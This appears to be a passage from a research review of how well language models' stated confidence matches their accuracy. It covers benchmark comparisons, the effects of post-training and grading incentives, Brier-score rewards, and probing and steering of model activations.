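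Kadavath and colleagues also trained the models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. They sampled 30 answers to each question and used the share that were correct as the training target. On trivia, the largest model's predictions had an AUROC of 0.864. With training on trivia alone, the AUROC was 0.928 for arithmetic but only 0.606 for guessing the last word of a passage. Scores on the unfamiliar tasks tended to rise with model size, which is some evidence that larger models have better discrimination as well as better calibration.

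Larger models were better calibrated overall, but the researchers found no noticeable correlation between accuracy and calibration across the BIG Bench tasks.

### Eighty models on one exam

Three years later, Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) published a much larger comparison, *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*. They tested 80 models with 0.6 billion to 671 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with about 12,000 multiple-choice questions.

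The model was asked in a single prompt to write a short analysis, an option letter and a confidence from 0 to 100, and to hedge in words if it was unsure. Its response provided three measures of confidence. The first was the stated number. The second was the geometric mean of the token probabilities over the whole response, which covers much more than the answer. The third was a score for hedging, given by a second model that read the response with the number removed and judged how certain it sounded.

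Verbal hedging had the lowest ECE and the highest AUROC averaged over all the models, roughly 10% better than the next best measure. The effect of size is easiest to see in the Qwen3 family, whose models had similar training.

| Qwen3 model (parameters) | Accuracy | ECE: stated number | ECE: token probability | ECE: hedging | AUROC: stated number | AUROC: token probability | AUROC: hedging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
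| 0.6 billion | 0.248 | 0.663 | 0.579 | 0.356 | 0.526 | 0.570 | 0.763 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.399 | 0.499 | 0.539 | 0.337 | 0.584 | 0.616 | 0.778 |
| 4 billion | 0.529 | 0.370 | 0.418 | 0.328 | 0.691 | 0.654 | 0.743 |
| 8 billion | 0.587 | 0.320 | 0.363 | 0.299 | 0.712 | 0.572 | 0.732 |
| 14 billion | 0.632 | 0.266 | 0.292 | 0.247 | 0.704 | 0.700 | 0.723 |
| 32 billion | 0.697 | 0.228 | 0.149 | 0.218 | 0.689 | 0.688 | 0.705 |

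ECE falls on all three measures as models get larger. AUROC for the stated number rises from near chance to about 0.7 at four billion parameters and then levels off, while AUROC for hedging falls. Tao and colleagues explain that small models often fail to follow the instructions, the judging model scores their unclear answers as uncertain, and most of those answers are wrong. The high AUROC of hedging in small models therefore partly reflects unclear writing. This weakens the case for hedging as the best measure overall, since many of the 80 models are small. Agreement among repeated answers, which the researchers tested on only six Qwen models, kept improving with size, from an AUROC of 0.628 in the smallest to 0.817 in the largest.

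Accuracy is a poor predictor of calibration across model families. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3 each answered between 77% and 79% of the questions correctly, but the expected calibration error (ECE) of their stated confidence was 0.176, 0.177 and 0.081, respectively. Phi-4-reasoning answered 91.5% correctly, but its stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.578.

Tao and colleagues' main example of good calibration without high accuracy is doubtful. They report the accuracy of the largest Qwen3 model, in its reasoning mode, as 67% in their discussion but 88.0% in their full results, higher than GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1. If the second figure is right, the model has both high accuracy and low calibration error.

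### Rising accuracy and constant confidence

ECE can fall without any change in a model's confidence. Suppose a weak model gives 90% confidence to every answer and gets 55% right, so its ECE is 0.35. A stronger model that also gives 90% to every answer but gets 88% right has an ECE of 0.02. The stronger model looks almost perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is also better (0.11 rather than 0.37), but its confidence is no more informative, since AUROC is 0.5 for both models. If the stronger model got only 55% right on another exam with the same confidence, its ECE would rise to 0.35.

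Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, found nearly this pattern in eleven models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. The models answered school science questions from ARC-Challenge and questions about common misconceptions from TruthfulQA. Every model's median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 on both tests. On the science questions, accuracy in the Qwen2.5 family rose from 33.7% in the smallest model to 91.8% in the largest, and ECE fell from 0.497 to 0.023, but AUROC rose only from 0.522 to 0.655. Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters is close to the invented example, with 89.2% of answers right, an ECE of 0.068 and an AUROC of 0.509.

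The same model can also look well or badly calibrated depending on the test. The seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 had an ECE of 0.043 on the science questions and 0.211 on TruthfulQA. Its accuracy was 19 percentage points lower on TruthfulQA, which accounts for most of the difference.

Tao's figures fit this explanation. When a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy, so ECE plus accuracy equals average confidence. For stated confidence, this sum is between 0.90 and 0.93 for all six Qwen3 models in the table, although accuracy nearly triples across them. Reasoning has a similar effect. Tao and colleagues say Qwen3's reasoning mode improves calibration without needing higher accuracy, but in their results it raised the accuracy of every Qwen3 model by 14 to 30 points. In the eight-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose by 25.3 points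 and the ECE of stated confidence fell by 24.7. Discrimination also improved, but less, with AUROC rising from 0.712 to 0.764.

Shen's attempt to use the confidence shows why the distinction matters. A formula fitted to 200 questions with known answers brought ECE as low as 0.02. Shen then looked for a confidence level above which a model's error rate would stay below 20%, with 95% statistical assurance. Shen found one for only three of the 22 combinations of model and test, and for none when the limit was 10%. In two of those three cases, the level let the model answer more than 93% of the questions. The model met the limit mainly because it was usually right, and its confidence did little to identify its errors.

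### Base models and the meaning of answers

Even weak models are well calibrated when their confidence is measured by how often they repeat the same answer, rather than by a number they state. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, measured this self-consistency with 50 samples per question at a temperature of 1, counting different wordings of an answer as one. They call a model semantically calibrated if these confidences match its accuracy.

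One study ran more than 650 tests on models with 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters, using trivia, hard factual questions and two sets of maths problems. Base models that answered immediately, in a word or a sentence, were nearly all well calibrated, including those with less than a billion parameters. Calibration error did not correlate with accuracy. A weak model can be calibrated because its answers vary more when it doesn't know the right one. If asked repeatedly where an obscure treaty was signed, it might name a dozen cities, with the most common one making up 15% of its answers. It is calibrated if its most common answer is right on about 15% of such questions.

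The theory behind this result begins with pretraining's logarithmic scoring rule. Suppose that on all questions where a model puts 70% on its favourite meaning, that meaning is right only 60% of the time. The model could then reduce its training loss, the negative of that score, by a simple adjustment. It would multiply the probability of every wording of the favourite by 6/7, and of everything else by 4/3, which changes 70% and 30% to 60% and 40%. The average change in loss on these questions is

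0.6 × ln(0.70 ÷ 0.60) + 0.4 × ln(0.30 ÷ 0.40) ≈ 0.092 − 0.115 = −0.023

If a model is miscalibrated over meanings, an adjustment of this kind can therefore lower its loss. Nakkiran and colleagues also prove the converse, so a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no such adjustment can lower its loss.

The researchers next assume that pretraining finds every improvement that is easy for the model to learn. This adjustment is easy to learn only if the model can tell, before it writes the first word, how likely it is to give each answer, though it doesn't need to know which answer is right. The researchers prove weaker versions of these later steps and support the whole argument with experiments.

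The theory predicts calibration for a question like "What is the capital of France?" but gives no reason to expect it when a model has to work through a problem, because the model can't predict its final answer before it reasons. Base models that reasoned before answering were poorly calibrated on maths. They were underconfident, because the most common answer was almost always right but made up only a small plurality of the samples. The researchers also trained small add-ons to predict a model's own distribution of final answers from the question alone. Where the add-on's predictions were accurate, the model was also well calibrated. The theory doesn't cover post-training that rewards preferred answers, which often made calibration worse.

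This theory does not include capability, which fits the lack of correlation. Among the overconfident models, most of which were post-trained, accuracy was related to calibration error mainly because it limits how large the error can be. A model that assigns 100% confidence to every answer has an error equal to its share of wrong answers, so an overconfident model with 90% accuracy can be off by at most ten percentage points.

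Kadavath and colleagues also tested base models and found that larger ones were better calibrated, but the measures differ. In lettered multiple choice, a model has to match each letter to an option and put its probability on the right letter. Small models may fail at this even if their free-form answers would show the right amount of doubt.

### Uncertainty over long texts

Testing a model on short answers reveals little about whether its uncertainty stays realistic over a page of text. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) examines this with a measure that needs no right answers. Entropy is the average negative log-probability (surprise) that a model assigns to text it generates, and log loss is the same average for text that people wrote. A model is entropy-calibrated if the two are equal. Its output becomes incoherent if entropy is too high and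 repetitive if it is too low.

In base models, entropy starts close to log loss and climbs as the text grows longer. Cao and colleagues measured this gap, or error, in four model families, up to 72 billion parameters, and fitted a power law in which the error is proportional to model size raised to an exponent. For encyclopedia articles and stories the exponent was around −0.05, so a model ten times larger has about 11% less error. For computer code it was around −0.3, so the same increase in size halves the error. In newer families the error fell faster with size, with exponents of about −0.13 for text and −0.35 for code. These rates are still slow. At an exponent of −0.10, reducing the error to a tenth would take ten billion times as much data.

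The proposed explanation is that language has a long tail of rare items. A model that generates a token it saw only once in training may continue incoherently, and its later text then builds on the mistake. If the frequency of the *i*-th most common item is proportional to 1/*i*^α, the probability of generating a once-seen item scales as *m*^(1/α − 1), where *m* is the number of training examples. For the code data α was 1.5, so the predicted exponent is −0.33. For prose α is close to 1 and the predicted exponent is close to zero, because more training text keeps adding new rare items. The three datasets tested match this relationship fairly well, but they are too few to establish it.

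### Frontier models on Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, provides calibration figures for many of the leading models. Each model answers the questions and states its confidence in each answer. Scale Labs' leaderboard for the exam reports root-mean-square calibration error, which squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them and so gives large gaps more weight than ECE does. On the leaderboard that Scale AI published in August 2025, the most accurate model answered 25.32% of the questions correctly and had a calibration error of 50 points. By autumn 2026, the leader answered 54.80% correctly and had a calibration error of 39 points.

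Wikipedia's article *Humanity's Last Exam* gives Scale's figures for several models as of May 2026. The last column of the table below adds the approximate calibration error each model would have had if it had stated 100% confidence in every answer.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (points) | Error with constant 100% confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Pro | 4.40 | 80 | 96 |
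| GLM 4.5 | 8.32 | 79 | 92 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.37 | 67 | 76 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.20 | 47 | 64 |
| Muse Spark | 40.56 | 50 | 59 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.32 | 38 | 56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.44 | 51 | 54 |

Stronger models have lower calibration error. Among the models for which Scale gave a figure on the autumn leaderboard, those with less than 10% accuracy had errors between 69 and 89, and those above 30% had errors between 20 and 57. But much of this difference arises because the largest error overconfidence can produce is the share of wrong answers, which falls as accuracy rises. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview has a far lower error than Nova Pro, but it is barely better calibrated than a model with the same accuracy that claimed certainty every time.

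Not every frontier model has this problem. Another model on the autumn leaderboard had an accuracy of 46.50%, almost the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's, and a calibration error of only 20 points. Average confidence can't exceed accuracy plus calibration error, so this model's average confidence was at most about 67%, well below the range that Shen found in small models. In April 2025, Scale AI had already noticed that OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini had much lower calibration errors on the exam than their predecessors. OpenAI's reasoning models also stated lower confidence on this exam than on easy school maths, so their confidence responded to difficulty, at least between tests. On the maths problems, Scale AI found o3 more underconfident than earlier models, although changing the prompt also changed o3's calibration.

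The exam probably exaggerates the improvement since 2024. Its makers accepted a question only if several leading models of the time failed it (or, for multiple choice, did no better than chance). Any model looks overconfident on questions chosen because it got them wrong, and newer models weren't used to choose them. Errors in the answer key also make a model look overconfident when it is confident and right. According to Wikipedia's article *Humanity's Last Exam*, a 2025 investigation by the research organisation FutureHouse suggested that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect.

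Calibration error will be even harder to interpret as scores rise. In September 2026 the exam's makers released a refined set of 1,000 questions, HLE-Diamond, on which Claude Fable 5.2 gets 80.2% right. At that accuracy, a model that always stated 100% confidence would have a calibration error of only about 20 percentage points.

### Willingness to admit ignorance

A model can also become more trustworthy by declining to answer. SimpleQA, an OpenAI test of short factual questions, scores each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. *SimpleQA*, a summary of the early results, reports that the reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview left far more questions unanswered than GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Something similar may be true of newer models. *Honesty & Hallucinations* summarizes Anthropic's system card (the safety and capability report that accompanies a model) for Claude Mythos Preview,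 and reports that the model did better than any other Claude model tested on nearly every measure of honesty. Those measures include resistance to false premises and to pressure from the user, so they don't show whether answers the model gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time.

Declining more often doesn't require better discrimination between the questions a model would get right and those it would get wrong. If a model that would get 40 of 100 questions right declines 50 at random, it gives about 20 right answers and 30 wrong ones. This halves its wrong answers, but about 60% of the answers it gives are still wrong. With better discrimination, it could decline 50 of the 60 questions it would have got wrong, and give 40 right answers and 10 wrong ones.

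How often a model declines to answer also depends on its developer's incentives. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that most benchmarks give no credit for a wrong answer or for "I don't know", so guessing can only raise a model's score. A developer who trains for high scores on such benchmarks has a reason to make a model guess, no matter how well the model can identify questions it would probably get wrong.

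### Why comparisons across models do not identify the cause

Models of different capability usually differ in size, training text, post-training, how long they reason and how well they follow a prompt, and any of these could change their confidence. Comparing sizes within one family removes some of these differences, but larger models still get more answers right, and accuracy directly affects ECE and the Brier score. This effect can also make a weak model look good. Kadavath and colleagues found that small models got good (low) Brier scores when judging their own programs, because nearly all the programs were wrong and always giving a low probability scored well.

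AUROC does not depend on accuracy as directly, but it does depend on which questions the model gets right and which it gets wrong. An exam that mixes easy and hard questions for a small model may be almost uniformly easy for a large one. The large model's few mistakes may be subtle or may reflect faults in the answer key. Kadavath and colleagues found that models of every size could tell right answers from wrong ones more easily when a smaller model had written the answers. An AUROC that stays at 0.7 as models grow could therefore mean that self-assessment has stalled, or that it has improved just enough to offset mistakes that are harder to detect.

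The models may not have answered the same questions. Tao and colleagues discarded an average of 17% of responses because a program couldn't extract an answer or a confidence from them, and they discarded up to 5,000 for the smallest Qwen3 model. Matching models on accuracy, for instance by giving each one a set of questions of which it gets 60% right, would remove the simplest distortion. But it wouldn't show whether size, data or post-training made the difference. To find that out, researchers have to change one of them while holding the others fixed.

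## Experiments that change a model's training or internal states

Post-training is the easiest part of a model's history to isolate, because its developer can test the same model before and after. The best-known comparison is in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints the report's two plots, which compare token probability with accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The two measures agreed closely before reinforcement learning but not afterwards. Both versions had the same size and pretraining, so the later training must have caused the change. However, the plots cover only one old model's token probabilities, and they don't show which part of the training was responsible.

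Nakkiran and colleagues compared the base Mistral 7B model with a version fine-tuned on example conversations and a version that had then gone through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred responses more probable and rejected ones less so. Only the DPO version was badly miscalibrated. Fine-tuning on examples uses the same logarithmic score as pretraining, which is a proper scoring rule, but DPO does not. In this model family, at least, training a base model to act as an assistant did little harm to calibration until the training score changed.

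### Overconfidence after reasoning training and distillation

Reasoning models go through another kind of reinforcement learning. The model works through a problem, a program checks the final answer, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B this way on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each question needs facts from two paragraphs. The researchers removed one or both from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed.

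Accuracy on HotpotQA rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, and the ECE of stated confidence fell from 0.53 to 0.37. On six other question sets, accuracy hardly changed and ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46. The drop in ECE on HotpotQA came entirely from the extra right answers. The trained model's ECE and Brier score (both 0.37) and its AUROC (0.50) are what it would have got by stating 100% confidence every time.

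*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, September 2026) reports a smaller effect in Qwen3-8B, which had already been through post-training and was very overconfident before the experiment. Training it on maths problems with a reward for correctness alone raised its ECE on eight non-mathematical benchmarks from 46.9 to 51.5 percentage points. About a third of that increase came from a small drop in accuracy.

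Distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher, also raises confidence. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examines versions in which the teacher and student are the same model, but the teacher is also given help such as a worked solution. The solution justifies the teacher's stated confidence of near 100%, but the student learns to state the same confidence without having the solution.

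Zhang and colleagues' remedy keeps the teacher's reasoning but replaces the teacher's confidence with the student's success rate over several attempts at the same question. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B on science questions under two distillation methods, SDFT and SDPO. The accuracies are calculated from the reported confidence and gap.

| Training | Average stated confidence (%) | Accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
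|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.7 | 31.0 | +58.7 |
| SDFT | 97.2 | 49.1 | +48.1 |
| SDPO | 93.5 | 80.6 | +12.9 |
| SDFT with the student's success rate | 38.2 | 50.0 | −11.8 |
| SDPO with the student's success rate | 77.0 | 80.3 | −3.3 |

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, distillation raised stated confidence in all eight combinations of model, task and method, but it raised accuracy more, so average overconfidence fell in every case. These results support a weaker claim than the paper's, which is that distillation traps models in severe overconfidence. The paper's remedy shows that stated confidence can change without much effect on the answers. It worked less well for a second model, Olmo 3 7B, which remained overconfident by 8 to 23 points.

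### Grading and the incentive to guess

Kalai and colleagues trace part of the problem to how developers grade models. When only right answers earn a point, an answer with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p*, and declining to answer scores zero. If a model has no information about someone's birthday, guessing a date has an expected score of 1/365, which is still higher than the score for declining.

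Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at most. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) distinguishes multiple-choice tests from open questions. On a multiple-choice test, even a model that knows nothing does better by guessing than by declining, since one guess in four is right when there are four options. On an open question, the model needs at least some relevant information before a guess is worth anything. The same incentive exists in training. When developers train a model on school maths problems, a common reward is zero for any response without the matching number, so an honest refusal scores the same as a wrong answer.

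A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs *c* points, the expected score of answering is

p − (1 − p)c

If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses c points and abstaining scores zero, a model with probability *p* of being right gains on average by answering when *p* is greater than c ÷ (1 + c). To make a model answer only above a threshold *t*, the examiner sets c = t ÷ (1 − t). For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is three points. (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of two, which matches a threshold of 67%.) They want examiners to write the threshold into the question, so that a model can be cautious on one test and bold on another. They also want this done in the main benchmarks instead of in separate honesty tests that developers can ignore.

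Language models guess even before post-training. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on base models' errors for arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which no pattern can predict. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It has learned the form of a sentence about a birthday, so it fills in some date. A model that always answered "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but it would be a poor model of the text. Calibration of this kind doesn't stop a base model from making things up. Post-training could teach it to decline, but the usual grading discourages this.

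The argument explains why models answer when they should decline, but not why they state high confidence when they answer. Under right-or-wrong grading, a model could guess every time and honestly report 20% confidence without losing a point. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, the researchers asked for a confidence level only at test time, so the reward for correctness never applied to it, yet stated confidence rose to nearly 100%. The likelier explanation there is that nothing in the training kept stated confidence from shifting as the rest of the model's responses changed.

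Changing the reward gives direct evidence that incentives affect whether models decline to answer. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) gave models credit for "I don't know" during reinforcement learning and varied the amount. Moderate credit cut wrong answers significantly without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. Leading models had not become more cautious when the prompt only described a penalty, so the incentive seems to work better in training than in instructions.

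### Supervised training on success rates

The most direct way to get calibrated statements is to train a model on the numbers it should give. Lin and colleagues did this in 2022 by training GPT-3 on its own success rates for different types of arithmetic problem. They checked whether GPT-3 had only learned to write out its token probabilities, and found that these did not explain its stated confidence. It also could not have copied human doubts, because its strengths in arithmetic were so unlike a person's. But every problem of a given type had the same target, so GPT-3 could have done fairly well by learning which types it tended to get wrong, without being able to tell whether a particular answer was right.

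In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) set a separate target confidence for each question, and filed the plan and success criteria before the experiment. The model was Gemma 3 4B, a small chat model that gave near-maximum confidence to 97.7% of its trivia answers. Cacioli had it answer 2,000 trivia questions ten times each and turned the number of right answers to each question into a target between 5% and 95%. The plan was to keep only questions whose most common answer was right, to avoid teaching the model falsehoods.

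The experiment failed. On 1,000 new trivia questions, the AUROC of stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. The filter caused the drop in AUROC. The model tended to get a question right all ten times or never, so after the questions it got wrong were dropped, almost all the remaining targets were 95%. A model trained on those examples can do well by writing "95" every time.

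Cacioli then removed the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions, an exploratory run that was not in the plan. AUROC rose to 0.774, while a control model trained on the same targets in shuffled order stayed at 0.501. However, the new model gave either 5% or 95% to nearly every answer. Answers at 95% were right 77.1% of the time and answers at 5% were right 22.3% of the time, so both were off by about 17 or 18 points. The model had learned to sort its answers into two groups rather than to state probabilities. Its accuracy also fell by 7.5 points, about as much as in the failed run, so the wrong answers in the training set were probably not the main cause of the drop.

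The training carried over only weakly to MMLU, which it did not include. AUROC there rose from 0.535 to 0.616. Accuracy rose from 54.2% to 77.4%, but 2,000 trivia questions are unlikely to have taught the model that much about law or physics. The trained model also answered in a different format, which required a different program to extract its answers, and the program could extract only 66 of the control's 498 answers. Cacioli treats the gain as something to replicate.

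### Adding a Brier term to the reward

Supervised targets have to come from somewhere, usually from repeated sampling. Damani and colleagues put the incentive into the reward instead. The model writes an answer and a confidence *q*, and a program sets *z* to 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

z − (q − z)²

The first term pays for a right answer and the second subtracts the Brier score. If the answer has probability *p* of being right, the model gets 1 − (1 − q)² with probability *p* and −q² otherwise. Its expected reward is

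p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

For any given answer, the chance *p* that it is right is fixed, so the model can only change the squared difference between *p* and its stated probability *q*. That difference is zero when q = p, so stating the honest probability gives the highest expected reward. An answer with a 70% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.49 if the model states 70%, and 0.40 if it states 100%. An honest model's expected reward is p², which grows with *p*, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

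The correctness term is essential because, with the Brier term alone, a model could answer every question with obvious nonsense, state 0% confidence and get a perfect score. Under the combined reward, nonsense at 0% confidence earns nothing, while a guess with a 30% chance of being right, stated at 30% confidence, earns 0.09 on average.

Some proper scoring rules would not work in place of the Brier score. The logarithmic score, for example, has no limit on its penalty. With it, an answer that has a 30% chance of being right and is given with honest confidence would have an expected reward of about −0.31, while deliberate nonsense given with 0% confidence would get zero. Nonsense would have a higher expected reward than any honest answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right.

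The proof treats the answer's correctness as probabilistic, although the answer to a quiz question is either right or wrong. Damani and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and add that a predictor with limited information or computing power may still be uncertain.

Damani and colleagues compared this reward with a reward for correctness alone, and with a second model trained to judge the first model's solutions. They trained all the models in the table on HotpotQA.

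| Confidence measure | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Six other sets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, stated | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward, stated | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward, token probability | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 53.9% | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Correctness reward, second model as judge | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
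| Correctness and Brier reward, stated | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The Brier term nearly removed the calibration error on HotpotQA but lowered accuracy by about one point. Much of the benefit carried over to the other question sets, where AUROC stayed at 0.68, but the ECE of 0.21 was still large. On unfamiliar questions, the trained model also gave mutually exclusive answers confidences that added up to more than 100%.

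The new reward improved calibration more than the extra thinking that came with it. The model had learned to analyze its uncertainty in writing before giving a number. When the researchers told it to skip the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09. When they had the correctness-only model write such an analysis, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

### Giving reinforcement learning more numbers to try

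A model trained with rewards learns only from the outputs it tries. Wang and colleagues point out that this is an obstacle when a model nearly always states the same few high confidences. In answers they sampled from three models, fewer than 5% of the stated confidences were below 50%, even though many answers were wrong.

The push towards any number is proportional to how often the model already writes it. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model writes "95" as its confidence 98% of the time and "30" 2% of the time. The Brier term favours "30", but the model writes it so rarely that the push towards it is about one-thirteenth as strong as it would be if the model wrote each number half the time.

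Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised training before reinforcement learning. Qwen3-8B produces 50 responses to each maths problem. The target confidence for each response is halfway between the success rate on that problem and the response's own result (1 or 0). If 30 of the 50 responses are right, the success rate is 60%, so right responses get a target of 80% and wrong ones a target of 30%. The average target is still 60%, so a model that can't tell its right responses from its wrong ones does best by giving 60% every time. If it can tell them apart, it fits the targets better by giving the right ones higher confidence.

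CalibSFT also avoids the two problems Cacioli ran into. It uses equal numbers of examples for every target value, because 61% of the raw targets were exactly 0% or 100%. It keeps the wrong responses so that the model learns to express low confidence, but trains only on their confidence, not their reasoning.

Wang and colleagues then applied five published confidence-training methods, with and without this preparation. The table shows the results for Damani's reward, averaged over eight maths benchmarks and eight on other subjects.

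| Training of Qwen3-8B | Maths: accuracy (%) | ECE (points) | AUROC | Other subjects: accuracy (%) | ECE (points) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3 | 34.4 | 0.72 | 45.4 | 46.9 | 0.66 |
| CalibSFT only | 58.5 | 14.2 | 0.80 | 46.4 | 25.5 | 0.61 |
| Damani's reward only | 65.3 | 14.5 | 0.82 | 44.0 | 31.2 | 0.69 |
| CalibSFT, then Damani's reward | 67.2 | 8.6 | 0.86 | 45.7 | 18.2 | 0.71 |

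Supervised training alone made discrimination worse on other subjects, even as calibration improved. The model had learned to be less confident in general without learning which unfamiliar answers to doubt. Combining CalibSFT with the five methods worked best, and all five then had an ECE between 17 and 19 points outside maths and an AUROC between 0.63 and 0.74.

These experiments show what comparisons across models could not, that training alone can greatly improve calibration while the model's size and pretraining stay fixed and its accuracy barely changes. The improvement is smaller on unfamiliar tasks, and discrimination shows the largest drop.

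### What a model's activations contain

Training changes what a model writes. To find out what information the model already had, researchers can examine its activations, the thousands of numbers it computes at each token in each layer. A linear probe is a weighted sum of these numbers, with weights fitted on examples to predict, for instance, whether an answer will be right. Cacioli fitted such probes to Gemma 3 4B before training it. The best had an AUROC of 0.837, compared with 0.554 for the model's stated confidence, so the activations held far more information about the model's errors than its stated confidence did.

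*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) examines how stated confidence relates to success rate in three models of seven or eight billion parameters. The researchers had each model answer each question 50 times, then fitted a probe to predict its success rate from its activations just before it began to answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output correlated at 0.80 with the success rate. A second probe predicted the confidence the model would state.

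A probe's weights define a direction in activation space, and the cosine between two directions is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. For these two probes, it was below 0.04 in every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that a model represents its likely accuracy and the confidence it will state in separate places, and that overconfidence is a failure to read out information the model already has. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, so the two probes' directions were no more alike than would be expected by chance. Comparing ten directions for each gave the same result.

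They then tested whether the second direction affects what the model writes. They collected activations for the same question under prompts that led to high confidence and prompts that led to low confidence, and averaged the differences. Adding a multiple of this average to the activations while the model wrote its rating, which researchers call steering, raised or lowered the rating. Llama 3.1 8B stated an average of 45% on maths problems without steering, 18% with strong negative steering and 86% with strong positive steering. A direction found on maths problems also worked on trivia, though only weakly in Qwen2.5-7B, where the average ranged from 53% to 64%.

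Steering alone makes a model more or less confident about everything. To improve calibration, Miao and Ungar used the first probe to estimate the model's success rate on each problem, then chose the amount of steering that would make the model state that estimate as its confidence. On maths problems, ECE fell from 14.9 to 3.7 points in Llama, from 35.1 to 3.3 in Mistral and from 36.0 to 10.7 in Qwen. The calibrated number comes from the probe, which the researchers fitted to graded answers, and steering makes the model repeat it. A program could print the probe's estimate directly, without steering. The result confirms that the model's internal states contain information about its chance of success, but leaves open whether the model can use that information unaided.

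Another of Miao and Ungar's findings is less secure. When one prompt asked for both a solution and a confidence rating, the directions for confidence and accuracy were negatively aligned, with a cosine as low as −0.63. They call this reasoning contamination and suggest that working on a problem distorts the rating. But their prompt asked for the rating before the solution, so the model had not yet written any working that could distort it. Something about the combined request changed the result, but it may have nothing to do with reasoning.

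A model may also fail to express in numbers uncertainty that it can express in words. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, gave Qwen3-4B short stories in which, for example, a pencil is in one of three boxes and only one box has been ruled out. Asked whether the pencil was in a particular box, the model was wrongly certain in 14% of such stories when it answered in a sentence, in 27% when it could say "I don't know", and in 80% when it had to rate its confidence from 1 to 5. The rating prompt asked for confidence in "the answer" before the model had given one, which may explain some of the ratings of 5. The researchers then found 20 internal features that were active when the model wrote "might" or "could", and amplified them in the cases it had got wrong. This corrected 32 of 34 errors in sentences and 30 of 82 errors with "I don't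 know", but only 1 of 241 errors with ratings.

### When a model computes its confidence

A language model could compute its confidence only when asked for it, or compute it earlier and retrieve the result when asked. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tested this mainly on Gemma 3 27B with trivia questions. All the authors work for Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemma models. A language model's activations at each token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the activations at the line break straight after the answer can't depend on the request for a rating, which comes later. If those activations already determine the rating, the model must have computed its confidence before being asked.

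Steering at the line break changed the later rating, but steering at the next token had no effect on it. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the activations at the line break with those from a different question. When they put activations from a low-confidence answer into a high-confidence one, the rating fell, although the text of the question and answer stayed the same. The reverse swap, from a high-confidence answer into a low-confidence one, raised the rating.

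The researchers then cut connections inside the model. When they stopped the final token before the rating from drawing on the question and answer, about 10% of ratings changed, no more than when they cut an irrelevant connection. When they stopped it from drawing on the line break, about 21% changed. Cutting the link from the answer to the line break had a similar effect, but in earlier layers. This order fits a process in which the model evaluates its answer as it finishes writing, stores the result at the line break and retrieves it when asked. Most ratings didn't change after these cuts, so this can't be the only route, and Kumaran and colleagues describe it as the dominant one among several. They found much the same pattern in Qwen 2.5 7B and in a reasoning model, where the confidence was also spread through the reasoning text.

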